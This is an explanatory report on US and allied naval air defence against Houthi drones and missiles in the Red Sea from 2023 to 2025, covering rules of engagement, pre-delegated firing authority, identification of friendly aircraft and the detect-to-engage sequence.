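# Pre-delegated naval air defence in the Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

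## The Red Sea campaign and the equipment of its warships

From October 2023, American and allied warships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden shot down drones and missiles that the Houthis launched from Yemen at Israel, merchant ships and the warships themselves. The Houthis are an Iranian-backed Shia Islamist movement that seized the Yemeni capital, Sanaa, in 2014 and controls the most populous parts of the country. Captains rarely had time to ask a superior for permission to fire at an incoming missile, so they relied on permission they already held, known as pre-delegated authority. This authority protected ships through a long series of attacks, but on 22 December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg used it against two American fighters, destroying one.

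### Chronology

The Red Sea leads to the Suez Canal and is part of the shortest sea route between Europe and Asia. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, deputy commander of US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, told CBS News that the Red Sea carries 15 percent of world trade (*U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*). At the southern end, ships must pass through the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 16 nautical miles (30 km) wide with Yemen on its eastern side.

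The destroyer USS Carney made the first shootdowns on 19 October 2023, twelve days after Hamas attacked Israel, bringing down four cruise missiles and 15 drones heading north toward Israel. In November the Houthis began attacking merchant ships. They said they would attack only ships linked to Israel, to force a ceasefire in Gaza, but they fired at vessels with ties to dozens of countries. The largest container lines began sending their ships around Africa instead, which according to CBS News added up to a month and a million dollars in fuel to a round trip.

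On 18 December 2023 the United States announced Operation Prosperity Guardian, a coalition to protect shipping. It grew to more than 20 nations, though the United States supplied most of the ships, aircraft and firepower. The attacks continued, and on the night of 11 to 12 January 2024 American and British forces began bombing Houthi launch sites and radars in Yemen. The European Union started a separate naval mission, Operation Aspides, on 19 February 2024. Its ships may shoot down weapons that threaten them or the vessels they escort, but they take no part in strikes on land.

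By then about 7,000 American sailors were in the Red Sea. Cooper said that the Navy had last fought at this scale and intensity, for months on end, in the Second World War. In January 2024, Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, gave Military Times a more recent comparison, the gunfire missions off Vietnam. Neither precedent involved the mixture of weapons used in the Red Sea.

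A ceasefire in Gaza in January 2025 brought a lull at sea. In March the Houthis threatened to resume their attacks on Israeli shipping, and on 15 March the United States opened Operation Rough Rider, a bombing campaign that lasted 52 days. Cooper said in written testimony to the Senate that it was meant to weaken the Houthis and "ultimately compel them to cease their attacks". A truce mediated by Oman followed on 6 May. On 24 June Cooper told senators that both sides were keeping to it (Fabey, *CENTCOM official notes US naval freedom of navigation in Red Sea*). The truce protected only American ships, and in July the Houthis sank two merchant vessels, Magic Seas and Eternity C.

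The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 brought American destroyers back into action in the region, and USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). The Houthis and Saudi Arabia resumed their war in July 2026, and by late November the Houthis were claiming attacks on the Red Sea port of Jeddah (MarineLink, 2026, *Houthis Claim Attacks on Saudi Arabia's Jeddah Port, Gas Facilities*).

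### The weapons the Houthis fired

On the night of 9 January 2024, the Houthis launched a single attack toward the southern Red Sea with three types of weapon that fly differently: 18 one-way attack drones, two anti-ship cruise missiles and an anti-ship ballistic missile. Four destroyers, including the British HMS Diamond, and fighters from the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower shot them all down.

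A one-way attack drone is a small pilotless aircraft, usually driven by a propeller, that carries a warhead and destroys itself on impact. A cruise missile also has wings, but its jet engine makes it several times faster. Anti-ship cruise missiles finish their flight just above the waves, using a seeker to find the ship. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel early, coasts through a high arc and falls on its target; the anti-ship version can steer during the descent. The Houthis were the first to use anti-ship ballistic missiles in a conflict. The figures below are approximate because many are based on public information about the Iranian designs behind the Houthis' weapons.

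| Weapon | Speed | Height | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | 180 to 250 km/h | From under 100 metres to a few thousand metres | Up to about 2,000 km |
| Anti-ship cruise missile | 900 to 1,050 km/h, just below the speed of sound | A few metres to tens of metres on the final run | Mostly 40 to 300 km; up to about 800 km for one type |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile | Up to about five times the speed of sound | Tens of kilometres at the top of the arc | About 120 to 500 km |

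Height matters as much as speed, because radar beams travel in nearly straight lines and the sea curves away beneath them. A ship's radar can first detect an object at a distance of roughly 4.1 × (√a + √h) kilometres, where a is the height of the antenna and h the height of the object, both in metres. For an antenna 15 metres above the water, a cruise missile at 5 metres comes over the horizon about 25 km away, and a drone at 300 metres nearly 90 km away. The horizon hardly limits detection of a ballistic missile high on its arc, but the missile covers the remaining distance very fast.

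Drones are the slowest of these weapons and the hardest to tell from other aircraft. A radar measures where an object is and how it moves, and a drone at 200 km/h moves much like a helicopter or a light aeroplane. The strength of the echo is of limited help because it varies with the angle at which the beam strikes the object. Helicopters from the carriers and some of the destroyers were flying over the same waters, as were American surveillance drones. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone and missed.

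Faster objects can also be hard to identify. A fighter returning to its carrier descends toward a group of warships on a steady course, and for part of the approach its track can resemble that of an incoming cruise missile. Speed and height narrow the possibilities but are not enough to identify the object.

### Radar, tracks and the combat information center

Most of the American ships in the campaign were Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, with crews of about 300. Cruisers such as Gettysburg are somewhat larger and carry more missiles. Both types use Aegis, the combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and weapons.

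The main radar on these ships has four flat antennas that together cover every direction. It steers its beams electronically, without turning, and can follow more than a hundred objects at once. The Aegis computers compare each new echo with earlier ones. When a series of echoes fits one moving object, they open a track, a numbered record of that object's position, course, speed and height. Every track also carries an identity label, such as friend, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile. Unlike the radar's measurements, the label is an inference by a sailor or a software rule from the evidence available at that moment, and a mistaken "hostile" looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

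The crew fights the ship from the combat information center (CIC), a dark, windowless room full of consoles. The tactical action officer (TAO) runs a watch of 10 to 20 people there and fights the ship on the captain's behalf. When an attack seems likely, the captain usually comes to the CIC too. Under them, one officer coordinates the air battle. Other members of the watch identify tracks, operate the missile system, listen for the radar emissions of incoming weapons, talk to friendly aircraft or manage the data links. They speak over headsets on several voice circuits at once, so no one hears everything. Aegis ranks the tracks that look most threatening and calculates which weapon can reach them. It can recommend an engagement to the watch or, in some settings, carry one out.

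### Layers of weapons

A destroyer's defences are layered by range. The outer layer is mainly the Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), which can reach aircraft and cruise missiles up to about 160 km away if the radar can track them that far. The newer SM-6 can also hit a ballistic missile in its final descent. The Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile covers the middle layer, out to about 50 km. At closer range, the five-inch deck gun can fire at aircraft and drones.

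The innermost ring of defence is the close-in weapon system (CIWS). The American model, Phalanx, is a gun with its own radar and an effective range of one to two kilometres. On 30 January 2024, a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx, which can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). Ships also carry electronic jammers, which can disrupt a missile's seeker or a drone's navigation, and decoys, which can draw a missile away.

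Officers and analysts disagreed from the first months about which ring to use. An SM-2 cost about $2.4 million, and James Holmes of the Naval War College told Military Times that crews generally train to fire more than one at each target. Two missiles cost nearly $5 million, while the drone they were fired at might have cost $10,000, by CBS News' figure. A ship also cannot reload its SM-2s at sea. Bryan Clark, a retired submariner at the Hudson Institute, suggested using Sea Sparrows, four of which fit into one launch cell, as well as guns and jammers. Holmes agreed that cheaper weapons were worth exploring but warned that letting drones come closer puts the ship and its crew at greater risk. Van Tol doubted that officers would choose to wait, because the habit of destroying threats as far away as possible is so ingrained in the fleet. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS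 Mason, did not think a price could be put on a crew's safety.

The argument was about money and missile stocks, but it also bears on mistakes. A captain who fires an SM-2 at long range is firing at a track, an object that nobody aboard can see. Waiting may bring better evidence of what the object is, but the ship loses the chance to use its longer-range defences. If the object is a missile, the crew may be left with a gun that reaches barely a mile.

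### How a ship recognises friendly aircraft

Radar alone cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from enemies, so warships also rely on two other systems, both of which require the friendly aircraft to take part.

In identification friend or foe (IFF), the ship transmits a coded radio signal toward the track, and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Airliners reply with a code that air traffic controllers use. Military aircraft can also reply in an encrypted form that an enemy cannot easily imitate, so a valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a Houthi drone gives none, but neither does an American aircraft with its transponder off or the wrong code loaded. A fault in the ship's own equipment can also make a whole formation of friendly aircraft appear not to reply.

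Link 16 is an encrypted radio network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and their own positions. It divides time into very short slots and assigns some to each participant. In its slots, a fighter reports its identity and its position from its own navigation system, while a ship sends its radar tracks. Everyone on the network should therefore have much the same picture, and a fighter can appear on a cruiser's screens as a friend before the cruiser's radar has detected it.

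The computers still have to match the fighter's report with the radar track of the same aircraft. If they fail, one aircraft can appear as two objects, one friendly and one unknown. If the fighter or the ship drops off the network, the friendly report disappears while the radar track remains. The watch can fall back on voice radio, flight schedules and what the aircraft's controller knows, but these all take time.

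### Permission to fire, given in advance

Pre-delegated authority is permission to fire that a commander holds before an attack begins and can use without asking a superior. In December 2023, USS Mason shot down an attack drone flying toward it in self-defence. *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time* (Correll, 2023) reported that officials said afterwards they were not sure Mason had been the target. American rules give every captain the right, and the duty, to defend the ship against an attack or an imminent one, so Mason's captain had held that authority since taking command. The people on board still had to judge whether this drone was a threat, but they did not have to be certain.

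Self-defence in this sense covers the captain's own unit. Firing at a missile headed for a tanker or an Israeli city needs separate permission, which superiors can also give in advance. They do this through the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, against whom and on whose decision a force may use its weapons. Advance permission matters because crews in the Red Sea often had only seconds to decide whether to fire and with what, according to CBS News. A request up the chain of command could easily have taken longer than the missile's flight.

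A captain with authority to fire still has to decide about each target, and can hold fire if something seems wrong, for example if the track is where a friendly helicopter should be or someone has just reported over the radio that a fighter is in difficulty. A weapon system in automatic mode engages any target that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. People choose the criteria and switch the mode on, so they make their decision earlier and for a whole class of objects. Once the mode is on, the system does not use any information outside those criteria.

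A captain who may defend the ship without asking a superior may also use that authority to set Phalanx to fire automatically. No superior then approves the particular shot and no one aboard chooses the particular target, whereas aboard Gettysburg a person gave the order to fire.

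## Who could order an American ship to fire

An American captain in the Red Sea could hold two kinds of authority to fire. The first came with command of the ship, and no superior could withdraw it. The second passed from the president and the secretary of defense to Central Command, then to the admiral commanding the Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, and on to the strike groups and ships.

### The standing rules of engagement

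American forces abroad operate under the same standing rules of engagement in peacetime and in war. The secretary of defense approves them, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them. The version in force when the campaign began dates from June 2005. In August 2023, seven weeks before USS Carney's first engagement, the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy, with many passages removed, to John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of declassified documents.

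Under the unclassified core of the rules, the commander of a unit always has both the right and the duty to defend it when someone commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property that the government has designated. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them. An officer at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on all the facts known to American forces at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

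A captain therefore does not have to wait for the enemy to shoot first. A shot can comply with the rules even if the target turns out to have been harmless, as long as the facts known at the time supported it. Because self-defence is an obligation as well as a right, a captain who wrongly holds fire may also have broken the rules. Unit self-defence extends to other American military forces nearby, so a cruiser may fire at a missile heading for the carrier it accompanies. A captain should use no more force than the threat requires and, when time permits, should first warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

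Protecting anyone else can require permission from much higher up.

| What the weapon threatens | Term in the standing rules | Who can authorise fire |
|---|---|---|
| The ship itself or other American forces nearby | Unit self-defence | The captain |
| American merchant ships and citizens | National self-defence | The captain in some emergencies; most of the conditions are secret |
| Ships, people or forces of other countries | Collective self-defence | Only the president or the secretary of defense, who can give permission in advance |

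In the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, military lawyers warn that their chapter on the subject is no substitute for the full rules, which are secret. Censors removed several passages from the copy that Greenewald received, including the examples of behaviour that may show hostile intent, at sea and in the air, and the procedure for declaring a force hostile. One sentence breaks off after "Missile capable aircraft may display hostile intent when". The censors left in a list of things to consider before firing at an airborne object in self-defence, including the difficulty of identifying the object by eye or electronically, the presence of civilian aircraft, and the possibility that an aircraft is in distress or its crew is lost.

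A regional commander can add measures to the standing rules, though some need the secretary's approval. Commanders at every level may impose tighter limits if they notify the secretary. Central Command has not published its measures for the Red Sea, so the public evidence is largely what officials said about individual engagements. On 24 February 2024, for example, American forces shot down two attack drones over the southern Red Sea. CENTCOM's *Feb. 25 Red Sea Update* (2024) called this self-defence and described the drones as an imminent threat to merchant vessels and Navy ships.

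That wording bears on whether Washington had declared the Houthis a hostile force. A crew can fire on a declared hostile force without seeing a hostile act or hostile intent, as long as it establishes that the target belongs to that force. The references to imminent threats suggest that captains were still judging each contact, although there could also have been a secret declaration. A declaration would probably have made little difference in practice, because it would not have made drones easier to identify, and once a crew knew that a contact was a Houthi attack drone, its intent was hardly in doubt.

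### A missile aimed at the ship

Raul Pedrozo, a professor at the US Naval War College, reviewed the first weeks of the campaign in the Lieber Institute's *Securing the Maritime Domain in the Red Sea* (2023). He gave a missile launch as an example of a hostile act, so unit self-defence covers firing at a missile coming toward the ship.

Superiors made clear that they would support a captain's decision to fire. In August 2024, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who had taken command of the Fifth Fleet that February, discussed the cost of the Navy's missiles at CSIS, a Washington research institute. He said he would "never question a captain for expending ordnance" against a missile descending from a hundred thousand feet at several times the speed of sound (transcript, *Preserving the Free Flow of Commerce in the Red Sea and Beyond*, 2024). No friendly aircraft in the area flew like that, so his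 remark is a poor guide to how he would have judged a shot at a slower track whose identity was less certain.

With a drone, the captain usually has to infer intent. Pedrozo argued that captains had done so correctly in the shootdowns he reviewed. He pointed to the Houthis' threats against American forces, their attacks on shipping, the type of drone, and the failure to answer the radio or heed warnings after coming within 10 nautical miles. He contrasted these cases with an Iranian drone that flew within 1,500 yards of the carrier Eisenhower in the Persian Gulf despite several warnings. The Americans condemned that flight as unsafe but did not fire.

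A captain thus could not justify firing at an aircraft just because it flew close and stayed silent. The captain also needed to know what kind of aircraft it was and who had probably sent it. Radio silence, like a missing IFF reply, is weak evidence on its own. Pedrozo made a similar point about the warning zones that the Navy announced in and around the Persian Gulf after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987. An unidentified aircraft does not become a lawful target simply by entering such a zone, although its approach and silence may count as evidence of intent.

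Lawyers do not seriously dispute a captain's right to stop an incoming missile, but they disagree about its legal basis. Gary Corn, then an Army colonel, argued in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense* that the standing rules take the law on when a state may resort to force, which fits national self-defence, and wrongly apply it to units and individuals. He thought this had blurred the line between defending a unit and attacking an enemy. In an armed conflict, a ship can destroy the other side's weapons under the law of armed conflict without invoking self-defence. The ship may fire at a missile seconds from the hull on either basis, but the distinction matters more for a launcher on land.

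### A drone heading for a foreign merchant ship

The three merchant ships that the Houthis hit on 3 December 2023 flew the flags of the Bahamas and Panama, so defending them counted as collective self-defence and needed permission from Washington.

Wikoff described part of this arrangement to CSIS. Operation Sentinel, which the United States started in 2019, allowed American warships to escort certain vessels through the Strait of Hormuz during a crisis there. In 2023 Washington extended those authorities to the Bab el-Mandeb so that its warships could escort ships that had signed on to Operation Prosperity Guardian. Wikoff did not say what an escort could shoot at, but an escort would have been of little use if it could not fire on a drone attacking the ship it was protecting.

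Wikoff stressed that the escorts were a national American effort, separate from the coalition. In August 2024 an Italian naval captain was leading the task force responsible for Prosperity Guardian, and the U.S. Navy later reported that responsibility had passed to one of its own destroyer squadrons. An American captain's authority to fire did not depend on who was in charge of Prosperity Guardian. American ships under American control follow American rules even when they work alongside a coalition. Even if the secretary places them under a multinational commander and that force's rules, they keep their right of self-defence.

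Under international law, the state whose flag a ship flies is normally responsible for protecting it on the high seas. Pedrozo, citing the Navy's legal handbook, wrote that American forces may defend a foreign ship when its flag state asks, or without a request when lives are at stake and there is no time to obtain consent. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1986, when it held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that collective self-defence requires a request from the state under attack. A crew that sees a drone approaching a Panamanian-flagged tanker has no time to contact Panama, so the American position depends either on consent in advance or on the exception for saving lives.

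The standing rules make an exception for piracy, under which a captain who is suppressing it may defend the ship under attack as if it were part of the captain's own unit. Pedrozo considered the Houthis' helicopter assault on the car carrier Galaxy Leader in November 2023 to be piracy. The law of the sea limits piracy to acts "for private ends", and he argued that these can include political motives, though he acknowledged that others often take the phrase to mean financial gain. Even on his reading, the exception does not cover a drone launched from the shore, because piracy must be committed by the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft.

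More than one of these grounds often applies at once, because escort duty keeps a destroyer close to the ship it protects, and a drone flying toward one is flying toward both. On 29 November 2023, USS Carney was escorting a Navy supply ship and an American-flagged merchant vessel carrying military equipment when a drone approached. The captain could have cited the danger to any of the three ships. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the captain believed the drone threatened Carney and had acted in unit self-defence, the ground that required no one else's permission.

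A year later, the destroyers USS Stockdale and USS O'Kane were escorting three American-flagged merchant ships through the Gulf of Aden when the Houthis attacked. CENTCOM (2024) reported that the destroyers defeated all the weapons, including three anti-ship ballistic missiles, and that no ship was damaged. Because the merchant ships were American, the captains did not need permission for collective self-defence or the consent of another government. If one of the ships had flown a Panamanian flag, a captain defending only that ship would have needed authority from Washington, even though the missiles and the time available would have been the same.

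### USS Carney on 19 October 2023

Carney's first engagement is harder to classify because the weapons were probably flying past the ship toward Israel. American authorities later concluded that they were probably not aimed at Carney or any other American target. The U.S. Navy reported that the engagement lasted ten hours and involved four missiles, while Pedrozo, writing seven weeks after the event, counted three.

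If that was already clear when Carney fired, unit self-defence did not cover the shots. Pedrozo wrote that the action was "purportedly" an exercise of collective self-defence, the right under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter to help another state under attack. Under the standing rules, the captain would then have needed permission from the president or the secretary of defense to defend Israel. The Pentagon named no rule in its statement, but presented the engagement as a demonstration of the air defence network that the United States had built in the region and was ready to use to protect its partners. This is consistent with permission given in advance, but does not prove that Carney's captain had it.

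The captain may also have fired the early shots in self-defence. When the attack began, the crew would have seen objects leaving Yemen in the ship's general direction without knowing where they would turn, and the rules judge a decision by what American forces knew at the time. Self-defence is a weaker explanation for shots fired hours later. By the end of the attack, the crew had seen many weapons take a similar course, and superiors had had time to confirm or extend the ship's permission to fire. Both kinds of authority may therefore have applied on the same day.

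Pedrozo concluded that in each of the drone engagements he reviewed, the captain correctly judged the drones to be an imminent threat to the captain's own unit, other American forces and nearby shipping. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the weapons of 19 October were probably not aimed at any American target. Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 51 applies to attacks by non-state armed groups, and most countries do not recognise the Houthis as Yemen's government.

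Washington can narrow or withdraw permission to defend Israel whenever its policy changes. A captain with no other legal basis for firing must then let weapons aimed at Israel pass, but keeps the right to defend the ship.

### Strikes on launchers in Yemen

Shooting down a drone over the sea normally destroys only the drone, while striking its launcher can kill people on another country's territory and widen a war. Planners of such strikes also often have time to ask for approval. In the first weeks of the campaign, the United States shot down only weapons in flight. VOA's *Houthis Lied*, a fact-check by the American government's international broadcaster, noted that Carney shot down drones during the attacks of 3 December 2023 but American forces did not strike Yemen in return.

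Presidents kept the decision to begin attacks on land targets. Barack Obama authorised strikes on radar sites on the Yemeni coast after the Houthis fired at USS Mason in October 2016. Joe Biden announced in January 2024 that he had directed the first strikes of the new campaign. The text of the standing rules is less restrictive than this practice, because its definition of self-defence includes pursuing forces that continue to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent. Read alone, that passage might allow a destroyer to fire at a Houthi crew reloading its launcher.

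It is less clear who approved each of the smaller strikes later that year. Central Command described many as self-defence because the missiles on the ground were ready for launch. Wikoff said strikes in Yemen had nothing to do with Prosperity Guardian and were meant to disrupt and degrade the Houthis' ability to attack ships. He began to call them "offensive", then corrected himself to "active self-defense strikes", a small example of the confusion Corn had criticised.

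Under the Biden rules, some high-profile strikes needed approval from senior White House and Pentagon officials, according to American officials cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*. In Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), a defence official said military leaders considered the White House too closely involved and blamed it for slow responses to fleeting targets. These complaints concerned strikes on suspected militants in general and do not establish what level of approval a particular request to hit a Houthi launcher needed.

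In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed the limits on airstrikes and special operations raids outside conventional battlefields and broadened the range of people whom commanders could target. He signed it in Germany during a meeting with leaders of Africa Command, the headquarters for American forces in most of Africa. CBS News first reported the directive in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, and Hegseth confirmed the story on social media by writing "Correct". Dan Lamothe reported in the Washington Post article *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* that battlefield commanders had already received permission to carry out operations without high-level approval.

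The directive, which was not specific to Yemen, let senior officers strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation, according to Air Force Times. Trump decided in January to restore the Houthis' designation as a foreign terrorist organisation, according to a House Republican Policy Committee memo, so the new rules could apply to them.

Trump himself ordered the bombing campaign that began on 15 March 2025, as the Pentagon's spokesman confirmed in *U.S. Punches Back at Iran-Backed Houthi Terrorists in Yemen* (Pentagon, 2025). At the same briefing, Lieutenant General Alexus Grynkewich, director of operations for the Joint Staff, said the president had newly delegated authority through Hegseth to the operational commander, which let American forces react faster to opportunities. The Washington Examiner's *US strikes on Houthis include 'broader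 set of targets'* linked this to the February directive, although the general's quoted words do not mention it. The targets were also more varied, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military Gains Latitude in Latest Strikes on Houthis* listed training sites, drone infrastructure, and places where the Houthis made and stored weapons. Within the campaign the president had ordered, the commander now had more freedom to choose what to hit and when.

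These changes did not affect a captain's authority to shoot down incoming weapons. Gettysburg fired on the American jets two months before Hegseth signed the directive.

### From the captain to the tactical action officer

The standing rules give the right of self-defence to the unit commander, who on a warship is the captain. The threat in the Red Sea continued day and night, and Carney's deployment lasted nearly eight months. The captain has to sleep, so he or she authorises the tactical action officer (TAO) on watch to fire the ship's weapons in defined circumstances.

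Captains delegate the authority to fire in writing. Their standing orders tell watch officers how to run the ship and when to call the captain. For combat, a captain usually adds battle orders, which specify which weapons the tactical action officer (TAO) may release, against which kinds of target, and when the captain must decide. The captain can change these orders as the threat changes, for example through written instructions for the coming night. A captain might let the TAO fire at once on a ballistic missile but reserve the decision about a slow, unidentified aircraft. The Navy does not normally publish such orders, so the exact division of authority aboard most ships in the campaign is not public.

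Commander Jeremy Robertson, Carney's captain, said he relied on this arrangement because anti-ship ballistic missiles left the crew only seconds to respond. In remarks to reporters that Task & Purpose published, he said he needed "100% confidence" in his tactical action officers, watch teams and systems. If he was in his cabin when a missile appeared, the tactical action officer might have to fire before he reached the combat information center.

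The captain's subordinates make some decisions. Geoff Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, described air warfare watchstanders who may flag an incoming missile and approve firing orders to the ship's other combat systems on the captain's behalf. A sailor also has a right of individual self-defence, but the standing rules treat it as part of the unit's right and let the captain limit it, so a watchstander who feels threatened cannot use it to override the captain's order to hold fire.

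Under Navy regulations, captains may delegate authority to subordinates but remain responsible for what happens aboard, so their main protection is to choose and train the watch well. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that this was difficult because sailors leave for new assignments between training and deployment. He said it was "a miracle" to keep one team together throughout. Captains might therefore be delegating to a watch whose members had not trained together for long.

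### The strike group and command by negation

An admiral commands a carrier strike group, usually from the carrier. The group has several warships that can fire at the same target, and if every captain decided alone, two ships might fire at one missile while a second missile got through. The admiral therefore puts one officer, the air and missile defence commander, in charge of air defence for the whole group. This is traditionally the captain of the cruiser, and the cruiser's combat information centre (CIC) then serves as the group's air defence headquarters.

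Kowalcyk and Rogers (2025), both Navy commanders, described how the cruiser's captain gets help from air warfare officers, who join the staff from squadrons of E-2 Hawkeyes, the radar aircraft that fly from carriers. These officers typically have more than ten years of Hawkeye experience. They come aboard during the group's advanced training and stay through the deployment, so the air defence commander has someone at hand who knows how the carrier's aircraft operate.

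The air defence commander works under command by negation, a method the Navy adopted during the Cold War to cope with large missile attacks. Before the operation, the admiral sets out the commander's authority and any decisions the admiral wants to keep. When a threat appears, the commander assigns a ship or fighter to deal with it and announces the action on a voice circuit. The admiral and the staff can listen and watch the tracks on their own screens. The action needs no approval from them and goes ahead unless the admiral orders the commander to stop or do something else.

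Announcing an action and proceeding unless the admiral vetoes it saves the time that a request and a reply would take. But the admiral's silence may mean that the admiral agrees, has not heard the announcement, or is still working out what the track is. The veto is also useless once the missile has hit. The less time there is, the more the method depends on the air defence commander being right.

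Who controls a track's label also matters, because ships in a group may identify the same track differently, one as an F/A-18 and another as a cruise missile. The former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that the identity has to be right because someone can "force order" a label on Link 16, so that it applies even if others disagree. A destroyer's captain may then have to decide whether to fire at a track that another ship has labelled hostile. The captain can still question the label if there is time.

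Each captain has a right of self-defence separate from the air defence commander's authority. A captain may fire at a missile coming toward the ship without waiting for orders from the cruiser, and the admiral cannot remove that right. A superior can still prevent a mistaken shot by telling the captain that the contact is friendly, because the captain then has no grounds for self-defence. The captain of Gettysburg was also the air defence commander for the Truman group. He could direct the group's fire under the admiral's supervision, and he could fire in defence of his own ship without the admiral's approval.

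## How an engagement ran and how many seconds it left

A captain with authority to fire still has to find out what is coming and hit it in time. Naval officers call the work between the first radar echo and the destroyed target the detect-to-engage sequence. A naval weapons textbook on the Federation of American Scientists website lists its functions as detection, localisation, classification, tracking, weapon selection and neutralisation. Crews in the Red Sea also had to identify the object as friend or enemy and get their own sailors off the open deck before firing. They had seconds to do all this against a ballistic missile, but could have a quarter of an hour against a slow drone.

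### From the first echo to a track

A destroyer's radar searches the sky continuously, but sailors in the CIC choose its settings. A more sensitive setting detects small, low objects sooner, but it also shows more clutter, the false echoes from waves, coastlines and the air itself. The former destroyer captain who spoke to Ziezulewicz said a crew had to adjust the settings for its exact location, allowing for the temperature, the atmosphere and the amount of sand in the air.

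The officer described "leaders", clutter that appears on the display as long lines, resembles an object approaching the ship at 780 knots (400 metres per second), and then vanishes. Aegis removes some clutter, and the watch discards more. Waiting a few seconds will often show whether an object is real, but a real one at that speed comes four kilometres closer in ten seconds. He feared that crews would grow complacent: "you'll drop clutter so routinely that you could end up dropping a missile".

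Once Aegis starts tracking an object, the watch can see whether it is heading toward the ship. If it is not, the crew may not need to fire. USS Mason encountered its first ballistic missiles in November 2023 while helping the tanker Central Park, and they fell into the sea several miles away. Business Insider reported that it was unclear whether the Houthis had aimed at the warships, the tanker or neither. The longer a crew tracks such a missile, the better it can predict where the missile will land, but the less time it has left to fire.

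A track can also end up with the wrong label after the crew has identified it. A drone and a returning fighter may be on the same bearing and at the same range, and differ only in height. The computer or a sailor can then confuse the two records, which officers call swapping tracks. This may leave the drone labelled "friend" and the fighter "hostile". The former captain said that crews therefore train to check a track again after first identifying it.

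### What the object is and whose it is

Classifying an object means determining what kind of thing it is, and identifying it means determining whose it is. Once an object is classified as a missile, its owner is nearly settled. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that he knew what a missile was from its speed and its origin in Yemen. Drones, he said, "just act like airplanes", which could belong to either side.

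The TAO often handles a doubtful track with a "hook and look", selecting it on the display and trying to identify it from its height, speed and course, any IFF reply and any Link 16 report. The former destroyer captain gave the example of an unknown track at 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres), flying at 340 knots toward the carrier. He would first think it was an F/A-18 and expect the ship's other systems to confirm that soon. He said identifying tracks this way was hard with a couple of aircraft, really hard with 15, and "very, very hard" with 15 aircraft as well as missiles and drones.

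The crew's first guess about a contact depends on what they expect. On a quiet day, a steady course toward the carrier suggests a fighter going home, but during an attack it may suggest a missile. The crew then depends on IFF and Link 16 to correct a wrong guess, and the same officer said that the systems a CIC relies on regularly go down. Gettysburg's watch made its mistake at this step.

Houthi tactics made a drone's course less useful as evidence of whether it would attack. In *Status of the Force Address as delivered*, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane (2025), commander of the Navy's surface forces, said that in late January 2024 the Houthis began using one-way drones that roved in "kill boxes", areas assigned to them in advance. Such a drone may fly past a ship or away from it before turning to attack, so a crew cannot dismiss a drone just because it is not inbound.

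The Houthis also flew surveillance drones. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the Eisenhower strike group, told 60 Minutes that early in the deployment his ships would detect a drone, and five or ten minutes later the Houthis would launch a cruise or ballistic missile (Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*). He concluded that they were using the drones to improve their aim. Once crews knew the pattern, a surveillance drone gave them a few minutes' warning, enough to bring the captain to the CIC.

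### Deciding, clearing the deck and firing

Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of USS Carney, said that before firing at a ballistic missile, his crew checked whether it was inbound, whether it was "in the envelope that we can engage", and whether anyone was on the open deck (Nieberg, *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*, 2024).

The envelope is the region in which a weapon can hit its target. It has a minimum range as well as a maximum, because a missile needs some distance after launch to turn toward the target. In June 2025, a drone off Israel came closer to USS Thomas Hudner than the minimum range of the ship's missiles. The crew fired the five-inch gun instead, according to Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026).

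The captain, or the TAO under the captain's orders, decides whether to fire and with what. Robertson said Carney's crew learned to use the five-inch gun on some targets because they were "predictable enough". An ordinary shell cannot steer, so the crew has to aim at where the target will be when the shell arrives. If the shell takes eight seconds, a drone crossing at 50 metres per second will have moved 400 metres.

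Crews save time by rehearsing. Stancy writes in *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment* that Robertson told reporters his sailors had used "pre-planned responses". These are drilled actions that everyone on watch starts on a cue, so the captain does not have to order each one separately. They work best when the crew has recognised the threat correctly, because the crew will act on a mistaken decision just as quickly.

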